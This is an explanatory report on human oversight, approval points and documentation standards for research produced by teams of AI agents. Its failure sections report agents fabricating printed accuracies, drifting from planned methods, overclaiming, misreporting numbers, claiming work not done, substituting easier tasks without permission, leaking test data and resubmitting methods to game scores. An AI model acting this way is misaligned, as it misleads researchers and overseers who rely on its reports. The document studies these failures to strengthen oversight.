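# Human oversight and documentation standards for research produced by teams of AI agents

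## What agent teams do in research and what makes a result credible

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as code execution or web search. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task or exchange results, often in roles such as planner, experimenter and reviewer. Some of these systems cover one stage of research, like Google's AI co-scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses for scientists. Others carry out a study from choosing a hypothesis to drafting the paper.

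Machines were doing science before language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam worked in one narrow domain that its engineers had prepared. Current systems need much less preparation. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave off-the-shelf coding agents a short description of a field, a folder of papers and an instruction not to stop, and within weeks had material for 45 papers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a larger effort in which thousands of agents worked in parallel on measurements from millions of brain cells.

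### From a question to a draft paper

In an invented study, a climate researcher wants to know whether streets with more trees stay cooler at night during heat waves. The researcher writes a one-page brief that states the question, names two public data sets (readings from 400 street sensors and a satellite map of tree cover), and sets a budget of 200 dollars and a deadline of two days. The brief goes to a planner agent, and the work then runs as follows.

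1. The planner sends a search request to a literature agent, which returns 30 earlier papers with a summary of each.
2. The planner writes an analysis plan: which nights count as a heat wave, which streets to compare, which statistic will settle the question.
3. An experimenter agent takes the plan, writes the code and runs it. Sixty sensors have gaps in their readings, so the agent drops them. It passes on a results table and a two-line note that leaves the sixty sensors out.
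4. An analyst agent reads the table and the note, but not the code, and lists the findings. The main one is that ten percentage points more tree cover goes with nights 0.6 °C cooler.
5. A writer agent turns the list into a draft paper.
6. A reviewer agent reads the draft, reruns the code and sends objections to the planner, which hands each one to the agent that can answer it. After two rounds the draft goes to the researcher.

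Real systems look much like this. In *BrainPilot* (2026), a system for brain science, the user instructs only a "PI" (principal investigator, or laboratory head) agent. Specialist agents do the research, a Writer drafts the report from their "handoff packets", and an Auditor checks it. The laboratory in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) has six agent roles that exchange written documents, with explicit assessments before key decisions. People assembled the apparatus and set its safe operating limits.

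In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), agents formulate the research question as well as carry out the study. A management agent starts the session and relays messages. A research agent does the study and sends its five best candidate questions, without its own scores, to a critic that runs on another model and returns one critique. A reviewer from a different model family then works on a copy of the draft, reruns the study and checks that the plans came before the results. Five consecutive runs each produced a revised paper, with all local computation on one laptop.

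Outsiders can check any of this only if the team keeps the necessary records. A run log is the time-ordered record of prompts, outputs, tool calls, errors and human interventions; in the tree study, it would show when the experimenter dropped the sixty sensors. A provenance record lists the data, code, model and earlier results behind each output. A claim-evidence link connects a statement in the paper, such as the one about 0.6 °C, to the exact file or calculation that supports it. Fujimura's research agent kept all three kinds of record, along with a single entry point that regenerates the reported numbers without calling an AI model.

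### Agents that share results

In the tree study, nothing leaves the team until the researcher releases it. By contrast, AgentRxiv, a preprint server for agents (a site that posts papers before peer review), lets teams of agents search each other's papers and read them as soon as they are posted. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, added the server in March 2025 to an earlier system, Agent Laboratory, in which agents with titles such as PhD, Postdoc and Professor review literature, run experiments and write reports.

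Schmidgall and Moor set the goal of raising a small language model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, through better prompting. A single laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence and raised the score from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory had no access to its earlier papers, the score stalled below 74%. Three laboratories working in parallel reached 79.8%, but they needed 120 papers and about three times the money.

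Some of the papers contained results that no experiment had produced. A routine for repairing broken code sometimes deleted the core of a method, or inserted lines that printed realistic accuracies without computing them. Schmidgall and Moor checked code and output by hand before they reported an accuracy, but other laboratories could read a paper as soon as it was uploaded. The models dated from early 2025, and the rate of fabrication has surely changed since, but made-up results can spread between laboratories in this way whichever model is used.

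AutoScientists (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, May 2026) has no planner. Three analyst agents propose experiments and six experiment agents run them. They coordinate through a shared log of every experiment, a registry of dead ends, the best program so far, and a forum where agents criticise proposals before the team uses computing time on them. In one run of ten cycles, without human intervention, the team improved a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. Gao and colleagues then froze the new method and ran it on all 217 data sets of a standard benchmark. The average rank correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.657 to 0.700, but the squared error got slightly worse, from 0.605 to 0.611, because the agents had optimised only the ranking score in their task.

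Sharing helps more on some tasks than on others. When Gao and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing one another's results and comments, the score on a cell-communication task fell from 0.924 to 0.435, while the score on a drug-safety task fell only from 0.867 to 0.853.

### How much people take part

Human direction means the decisions people make about a study's question, design, analysis and claims. Four levels of human direction are enough to describe most systems.

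| Level | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A person runs the study and gives single tasks to an AI model | A scientist asks a model to debug a script |
| Stage approval | Agents do the work but stop at approval points until a named person accepts the work so far | Agent Laboratory's "co-pilot" mode, if the person at each checkpoint must sign off |
| Topic and budget only | A person sets the scope and resources, restarts sessions, asks for write-ups, and leaves the science alone | The runs of Gusev and Bernal Neira |
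| No one after launch | People start the run and read what comes out | The protein run of AutoScientists |

The 936 agents that Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes also belong in the "topic and budget" row.

Published autonomy scales often measure something other than the human role, and their levels cannot be compared directly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, puts The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, at its top level, L4, because the system's results feed into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts the same system at L2 on a scale that also ends at L4, because people still verify and accept what it produces. Both placements are reasonable, but the human role matters more for judging evidence. That role is not a measure of the model's capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can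 change without changing the model.

"No one after launch" can also imply less human involvement than there is. Of the 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 21 have at least one point where a person can step in. Even in end-to-end systems, *Position* (2026) observes, people start the work and evaluate the final output. That evaluation can shape the evidence a great deal. Fujimura points out that the team behind The AI Scientist-v2 picked the most promising output for submission, and Fujimura therefore reports every evaluation run, good or bad. If a team selects one paper out of twenty, readers need to know about the other nineteen, whichever row of the table the study belongs in.

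Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for giving agents less direction. Their earlier tools involved them at every step and never got far enough to be judged. Once they stopped directing the agents, results came within a day. That is good evidence that less direction increases output, although the models also improved in the meantime. It is much weaker evidence that the results are correct, because the two researchers had not checked most of the work. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

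### What makes a result credible

Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and code. If a stranger runs the tree study's code on the same readings and gets 0.6 °C, the number was not invented or miscopied. The rerun would not expose the sixty missing sensors as a problem, because the code would drop them again. Human science often fails even this test. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study that could reproduce the results of only 26% of 204 papers in the journal *Science*.

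Replication means getting a consistent result from new data or a new experiment. Sensor data from another city and another summer would test whether trees generally have the cooling effect or whether it appears in only one data set. According to the same account, large projects replicated 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A replication that reuses a flawed method can repeat the error, so it is stronger evidence when the second team makes its own choices.

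In peer review, experts who did not do the work judge it, usually before publication. They can ask whether the question makes sense, whether the method fits it and whether the claims go beyond the data. A rerun cannot settle these questions. But reviewers are poor at catching errors. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, they found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters planted in a manuscript.

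Accountability means that a person answers for the result. A responsible author can explain a choice, correct or retract the paper, and lose their reputation or a grant over it. This gives the author a reason to test the result before publication and gives readers someone to ask afterwards, though it does not show that the result is true. Current guidelines at leading journals do not allow an AI system to fill this role because, as Schmidgall and Moor put it, such systems cannot consent to, verify or be responsible for what they produce.

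### What a team adds to the problems of one agent

A single agent can drop sixty sensors and fail to mention it, but in a team, other agents then build on the incomplete data. Suppose the missing sensors stood on the hottest, barest streets, where the heat had damaged them. The analyst has only the table and cannot know this. The writer then describes the finding as true of the whole city, and nothing in the text shows where the mistake came from. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that such mistakes spread because an agent typically accepts a dubious result as a premise for its own work, whereas a human colleague might question it.

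In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran teams on the same questions with and without a planted error and compared each agent's inputs and outputs. An agent may reject, revise or adopt an error, and very different histories can lead to the same final answer. A correct answer therefore does not show that the team handled its errors well, and someone has to read the agents' intermediate messages to find out. The comparison also had a practical use. When they gave retrieved evidence to the agent their model had identified, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

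A team's structure also affects how reliable its results are. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 configurations on tasks such as web browsing and financial analysis. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system merged their outputs unchecked, but 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked the outputs first. The tasks were not research studies, so these figures should not be applied directly to research. Still, checking outputs before merging them takes little effort and could plausibly reduce errors in research too.

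Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than it would with people, because agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one model fail together far more often than independent errors would predict. Using different models only partly solves this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so improving accuracy alone may not fix the problem.

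The loss can be measured in effective votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation *r*, the judges are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By this standard, the forum in AutoScientists offers less independent criticism than its size suggests, because all nine agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments. Fujimura's set-up does better because an Anthropic model reviews the work of an OpenAI model, although the critic that helped to shape the question also came from OpenAI.

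Agent teams can also produce more than people can review. Within the first day of one run, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents had written more notes than the two could read in a week. The drafts alone came to 1,699 pages, not counting the notes, formal proofs and code, and the subscriptions used to produce all of it cost 800 dollars a month. They estimate that a full review would take them months. Publishing assumes that authors check their work before reviewers take a second look, but here, they write, "the first look is already missing". An automated verifier, meaning an AI system that searches a study for errors, can take over part of the reading, but it reintroduces the shared weaknesses. In laboratory science, testing can fall behind too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect that as hypotheses become almost free, the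 scarce resource will be the money, equipment and materials to test them.

### Who sets the rules

Journals decide who may be an author, what authors must disclose and which data and code they must share. In computer science, conferences set many of the same rules and can revise them every year. Preprint servers post papers after a lighter screening, without peer review. Funders attach conditions to their grants. Research-integrity offices, in universities and in government, handle allegations of research misconduct, which US federal rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not honest error. Most of these bodies wrote their rules for a person using an AI tool, so the rules have to be interpreted loosely to cover a team of agents. A disclosure threshold is the level of AI involvement above which authors must report it. One that separates spell-checking from drafting, for instance,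 was not designed for a study in which agents also chose the hypothesis, dropped the sensors and reviewed the result.

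## How agent-run studies go wrong

Nothing in the tree study's draft paper indicated that sixty sensors were missing. In most documented failures of agent-run studies, the text is similarly fluent and complete, and the fault lies in the code, the logs or an unrecorded decision. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents attempt fifteen open research problems each. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the paper did not match the work behind it. Two smaller studies followed agents closely enough to show how such mismatches begin.

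### Four ideas, one paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline of six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents proposed ideas, stated hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, a coding agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Four machine learning ideas reached the experiment stage, and three failed. The fourth was that inconsistent answers from a language model might reveal an attempt to trick it into unsafe behaviour. It led to a paper on why that method fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 submissions.

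One of the failed attempts tried to combine a learned simulator with a planning algorithm. Training was slow, and the run hit its time limits with 1% of the steps complete. Claude Code treated the delay as an error and rewrote the script around a simpler, standard method, which removed the combination being tested. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and list it among the main causes of all three failures.

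The agents also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. The evaluation agent tended to read Claude Code's summary files instead of the raw logs, so it repeated their optimistic claims. In the drafts, Claude Code described the work as "the first ever paper" in its area. One test went ahead even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, scored 95% below its established level, which made beating it meaningless.

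Agents also repeatedly fell back on outdated software despite written instructions, and they lost track of earlier decisions as sessions grew longer. They lacked practical knowledge of the field. One plan, for example, involved training on fixed recordings with a method that has to learn by acting. They also designed weak tests, including one that used a single random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so nobody could tell a real effect from luck.

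People did more of the work than the conference's checklist suggests. On it, the pair reported that AI did at least 95% of both the experiments and the writing. But people chose the ideas after consulting researchers who had written earlier papers, and they stopped most of the failing experiments. In the successful attempt, degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in. People also edited the draft twice with Claude Code, the second time to tone down its claims. The study covered only four ideas, with hardly any repeat runs, so it can show that these failures happen but not how often.

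### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used stronger agents and stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and gave each to an agent. An author of the original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could delegate to subagents, and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits.

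The original authors set the questions without hinting at a promising approach. People intervened three times during the runs, to patch a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering apart from that patch. They surveyed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The graders found the opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

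The agents lacked judgment about when to persist and when to start again. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent discarded six approaches in fourteen hours after small tests on artificially altered data, then argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap". An AI reviewer inside the system had raised the same objection and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The prose suffered as a result. David Africa, the other grader, found the personas paper so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done and found.

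Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents did misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. That is good evidence for checking results at every handover.

A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, produced most of the same failures, although this agent found real data in which conditions had shifted. Two papers are a small sample. The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to defend. But AI reviewers with no such stake listed many of the same flaws, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

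### What gives each failure away

The failures fall into two groups, according to what a reader needs in order to notice them.

| Failure | Sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The cited work does not exist | Paper |
| Impossible result | A score is better than the data or method allows | Paper |
| Weak comparison | The baseline scores far below its published level, or there is only one random seed | Paper |
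| Overclaiming | A general conclusion rests on a few small tests | Paper |
| Drift from the plan | The final code lacks part of the planned method | Plan and code |
| Number from the wrong experiment | No run under the stated conditions gives that value | Result files |
| Work claimed but not done | A planned run has no log | Plan and logs |
| Leaked test data | The code uses test answers before the final test | Code |
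| Selective reporting | There are more runs than the paper mentions | Complete logs |
| Invented result | The code prints a number without computing it | Code |

Early systems made many errors that a careful reader could see. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested The AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Coding errors stopped five of twelve experiments. The other seven produced manuscripts, of which four contained wrong or invented numbers and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a section that read only "Conclusions Here". The system also labelled all its ideas novel, including some well-known techniques.

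One of those manuscripts reported an impossible result about cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform by testing it repeatedly on held-back parts of the data. The agent studied a variant that saves energy by using fewer rounds. This variant can at best match the full procedure, but in the agent's results it did better. The cause was in the code, which never reran the full procedure for comparison and tried only one of four planned settings. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) builds checks for this kind of result into its tasks. In one task, errors in the data limit honest accuracy to about 70%, and the grading rules count a much higher score without an explanation as fabrication.

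Invented references are even easier to check, because a reader only has to look them up. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models by asking them for references, and every model invented some, at rates from 14% to 95%. The models were answering requests rather than working in agent teams with search tools, so these rates do not carry over to finished agent papers. Reviewers may still miss invented references that end up in a paper. In the same team's survey of 97 researchers, 77% of the reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

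Errors that can be found only by checking a paper against the agents' files are harder to catch and more common. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared each of 256 numbers in the papers from Lee and colleagues' test with the agents' files. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared somewhere in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they put this share at about four in five. One agent reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as that of its new method. Another presented a standard deviation as an average error.

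Some of the unsupported numbers may be invented rather than mixed up. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, so the agent may well have made the number up. Simply searching the files for a number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported values, so the reader has to check which run produced it.

The same papers contain examples of drift between what agents reported and what they did. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 passes through the data when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds after running nine. Gaps this small may not change a conclusion, but the reader cannot know that without the logs.

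Claude Fable 5 left out part of a study without noticing. It had planned to test four groups of methods at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the script's list instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Anyone who compared the logs with the original plan would have seen that these experiments were missing.

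Accurate numbers don't guarantee accurate prose, either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case where the same model produced correct tables but made three unsupported claims about how the study worked, including one about the purpose of a script. The author noticed contradictions and went back to the source documents.

Researchers set some data aside for a final test, and if those data leak into a model's development, its score will be too high. In Lee and colleagues' test, 23 of the 135 papers had this fault. Leaked answers and overclaiming also occurred among Maier's 936 agents.

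Selective reporting can also inflate results, even when the code for the published result looks clean. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this selection in passing or not at all. Little of the improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules. Agents can also choose data arbitrarily. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports tests in which Agent Laboratory's choice among candidate data sets depended strongly on their position in a list.

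Readers can look for these faults only if the team releases its files. *Autonomous Research Agents* surveyed 24 systems for such releases but did not count failures. It found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed for a rerun. So for most systems, an outsider could find a leak in the code but not the runs that the team left out. Only 38% reported any check that the idea was new, though this figure is less reliable because the survey's coders agreed less often about it.

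In a physical laboratory, even complete files may not show whether a result is correct. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an autonomous materials laboratory that reported new compounds in 2023. Other researchers disputed the claims in 2024, and the laboratory's team published a correction in 2026. A specialist has to re-examine the measurements themselves to catch this kind of error.

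### How common the failures are, and what newer models have changed

Measured failure rates depend heavily on who checks the papers and how strictly. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a multi-agent system that produced 166 papers on AI. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code, logs and raw output checked 140 of them and flagged integrity problems in 39, or 28%. In Lee and colleagues' test, an AI judge checked each paper against conditions written for that particular problem, and 84% failed at least one. A volunteer with several papers to review could easily miss the difference between 320 and 400 training passes, so 28% is probably too low. The 84% figure includes faults that may not matter.

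The choice of judge also affects the results. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents under test. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Neither rate shows that agents do worse than people. Human-written papers also contain coding errors, and their reviewers rarely see the output files that would expose a misplaced number.

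Comparisons between models within one test are safer. Lee and colleagues' counts for two developers' models, out of 15 papers each, show a clear improvement in honesty:

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code disagree | 15 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Numbers contradict the evidence | 12 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Work claimed but not done | 9 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
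| Test data used in development | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any integrity failure | 15 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Falls short of the scientist's conditions | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Evidence beyond GPT-6 Astra's own grading supports its lead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a conventional program, with no AI model in it, that traces numbers in the papers to the results they describe. It confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are minimum figures because the program fails to confirm many sound numbers. Claude Opus 5.5's progress is less certain because the program confirmed only 14% of its numbers. The judge examined only a few headline figures in each paper and may have missed problems in the rest.

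Two older failures, coding errors and fabrication, have become rare. Coding errors stopped nearly half of the experiments with GPT-4o, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 got through days of engineering with one outside patch. Lee and colleagues report that roughly 80% of the tasks in MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, produced fabricated or invalid results. In their own test, only two of the 135 papers presented a hard-coded number as a computed result, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM 5.3, both open-weight models. The older figure also includes experiments that were merely invalid, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

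Poor judgment has been more persistent. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agents checked their own work too leniently. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier without permission. For any given agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones. Only one of the 135 papers, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, and it still did not meet the standard of the scientist who had set the problem.

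## Deciding what people direct and approve

When Lee and colleagues' agents fell short of a requirement, someone who saw the work at that moment could have told them to try again. Approval points give people that chance. Nobody can review every step, so people have to pick the decisions that matter most. Most studies have seven: the question, the design, the analysis plan, whether to start costly or risky experiments, when to stop, what the results mean and whether to publish.

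### The question and the design

Agents that choose or reword a question may end up with an easier one, as some of Lee and colleagues' agents did. In the tree study, such a swap could easily go unnoticed. A city deciding where to plant needs to know whether new trees would cool a street. The agents could instead answer whether streets with more trees are cooler, because they compare streets that already have more or fewer trees. Those streets may also differ in traffic or in distance from a park.

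Before the agents begin, a person should write down who needs the answer and what they would do with it, then compare the agents' version of the question with that note. The person should also check the measure of success. AutoScientists raised its ranking score while its squared error got slightly worse, and only someone who knows what the predictions are for can tell whether that is a good trade-off. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of later work, so time spent on these checks is probably more useful than time spent on the draft.

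Mistakes in the design, such as a broken baseline or the sixty dropped sensors, are harder to repair afterwards. The approver should check the comparison, the rule for excluding data, the amount of data and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Approvers need the raw material to do this, because the experimenter's two-line note would give them nothing to object to. If they saw a map with all sixty missing sensors on the hottest streets, they would stop the study at once.

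### Fixing the analysis before the results

Agents make it very easy to analyse the same data in many ways. The tree study already has 108 possible analyses from combining three definitions of a heat wave, three treatments of gaps in the readings, four measures of night temperature and three sets of control variables. A person might try five of these analyses. In *No. 032*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) summarises a preprint in which thousands of agents, each with one part of a brain data set, finished in minutes what the researchers estimate would take people months.

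A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where no effect exists. If a team runs 100 independent tests and no effect exists in any of them, it should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false positives. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so if the team reports only its best result, it will almost always have a false positive to report.

The error rate is only somewhat better if a few of the hypotheses are true. If 10 of the 100 are true and the tests detect a real effect 80% of the time, the team gets on average 8 true positives and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of its findings are wrong.

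The 108 tree analyses are not independent, because they all use the same readings. If trees had no effect, the analyses would still produce about five false positives on average, but often there would be none and occasionally there would be dozens. A reader may take agreement among thirty variants as strong confirmation when all thirty reflect the same chance pattern in the data.

Advance registration, in which the team deposits its hypotheses and planned analyses, with a date, before it sees the results, limits false positives. A useful registration for the tree study would name one main analysis, the rule for excluding sensors and when data collection ends. It would also state how the agents may explore beyond the main analysis. They could run all 100 tests at a stricter level of 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Or they could search one part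 of the data freely and retest what they find in another part they have not examined. Of five false positives, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 would on average pass a retest at the 0.05 level. Real effects can also fail these stricter tests, so the team needs enough data to detect them.

Medical journals have required clinical trials to be registered in advance since 2005, and many journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before anyone has results. Both practices were designed for human researchers and would need to be extended to cover agent teams.

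The extension needs care because an agent with access to the data can run all 108 analyses in minutes and then register the best result as its prediction. A date on the plan proves little unless the outcome data stayed locked until then. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study at Anthropic that used such a lock. The agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small language models, and the operating system blocked them from accessing the final test data.

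The same study tied each plan to the code that carried it out. Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper with no results in it, covering the method, the data and the settings. The system froze that text and reused it word for word once there was a result, so the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or the paper left out something a reader would need to reproduce the method. Approval applied only to that exact code, so the agent needed a new approval if it edited a line, and the evaluator scored only approved code.

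The monitor and the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots. But the mechanism would work equally well with a person as approver, and it would have exposed Claude Fable 5's missing experiments if someone had compared the runs with the frozen plan.

A registered plan can still be flawed. If the plan requires agents to drop every sensor with gaps, the study is biased from the start. Agents will also find things that nobody planned to look for. They can report these as exploratory and state how many analyses they tried.

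### Spending, stopping, interpreting and publishing

When agents control money or equipment, a weak plan wastes resources that people cannot recover. Before an expensive run, the approver should see the result of a small pilot, the full price and the worst plausible outcome, and should know which result would change the next step. For physical experiments, people should also set limits that the agents cannot alter, as they did in the quantum-spin laboratory. Research on patients or animals needs an ethics committee's approval, whether people or agents designed it.

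Agents misjudge when to stop. Some settle on a method or give up too early, like the two that Kirgis and colleagues followed, and others keep trying until they get lucky. Chen and colleagues searched for cheating in the records of 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent accurately described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

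Testing data repeatedly as they accumulate also raises the risk of a false positive. If a team tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, that risk rises from 5% to about 14%. The registered plan should therefore include the stopping rule, and a person should approve any departure from it. Someone should also review decisions to abandon an idea, because these ideas rarely appear in the final paper.

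Interpretation is the step where writers overgeneralize from a few small tests. *Human–AI collaboration process*, a one-page set of rules for a project in which agents draft and audit a manuscript, reserves this step for the human author. Only the human can move a claim from "ai-confirmed" to "human-confirmed". If the human and the AI disagree on a fact, each records a position with a quoted source, and the manuscript reports both. This keeps disputes visible, but it could also lead to the heavily hedged prose that David Africa complained about, so the author should settle whatever a further check can settle. For each main claim, the approver needs to open the underlying result and ask what else could explain it. In the tree study, for example, a park at the end of the street might explain the result.

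The last decision is whether to publish. If agents make it alone, they can spread an error before a person has checked the work, as happened on AgentRxiv. The approver should see all the runs, including the poor ones, and any unresolved objections. In the detector study, the AI reviewer's record alone would have given a person good reason to refuse publication. The approver must also take responsibility for the paper, a principle that the European Commission's guidelines apply to researchers who use generative AI.

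### The case for less direction

All this takes time, and good evidence shows that some of it is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues studied ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It combined three to five benchmarks, and failure on any one of them reduced the total to zero. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

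For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each received one score with random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as a case for dividing the labour. The evidence that the methods work is stronger than the evidence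 for their margin over the researchers, since the top method for every fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, tested human direction more directly. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea and had to implement it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In 30 others, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so one more human idea at the start made no measurable difference. This does not show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same survey of earlier human work.

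Two other studies support this. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine agents had closed 97% of a measurable performance gap between two ways of training a model, after 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment more directly by giving a model a fixed research problem and limited computing time. The model designed the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so the model's programming skill did not count. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide, but even its lower end favours the model.

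### The case for keeping the choice of question

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

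The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77%, based on how often researchers outside the discussion agreed. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

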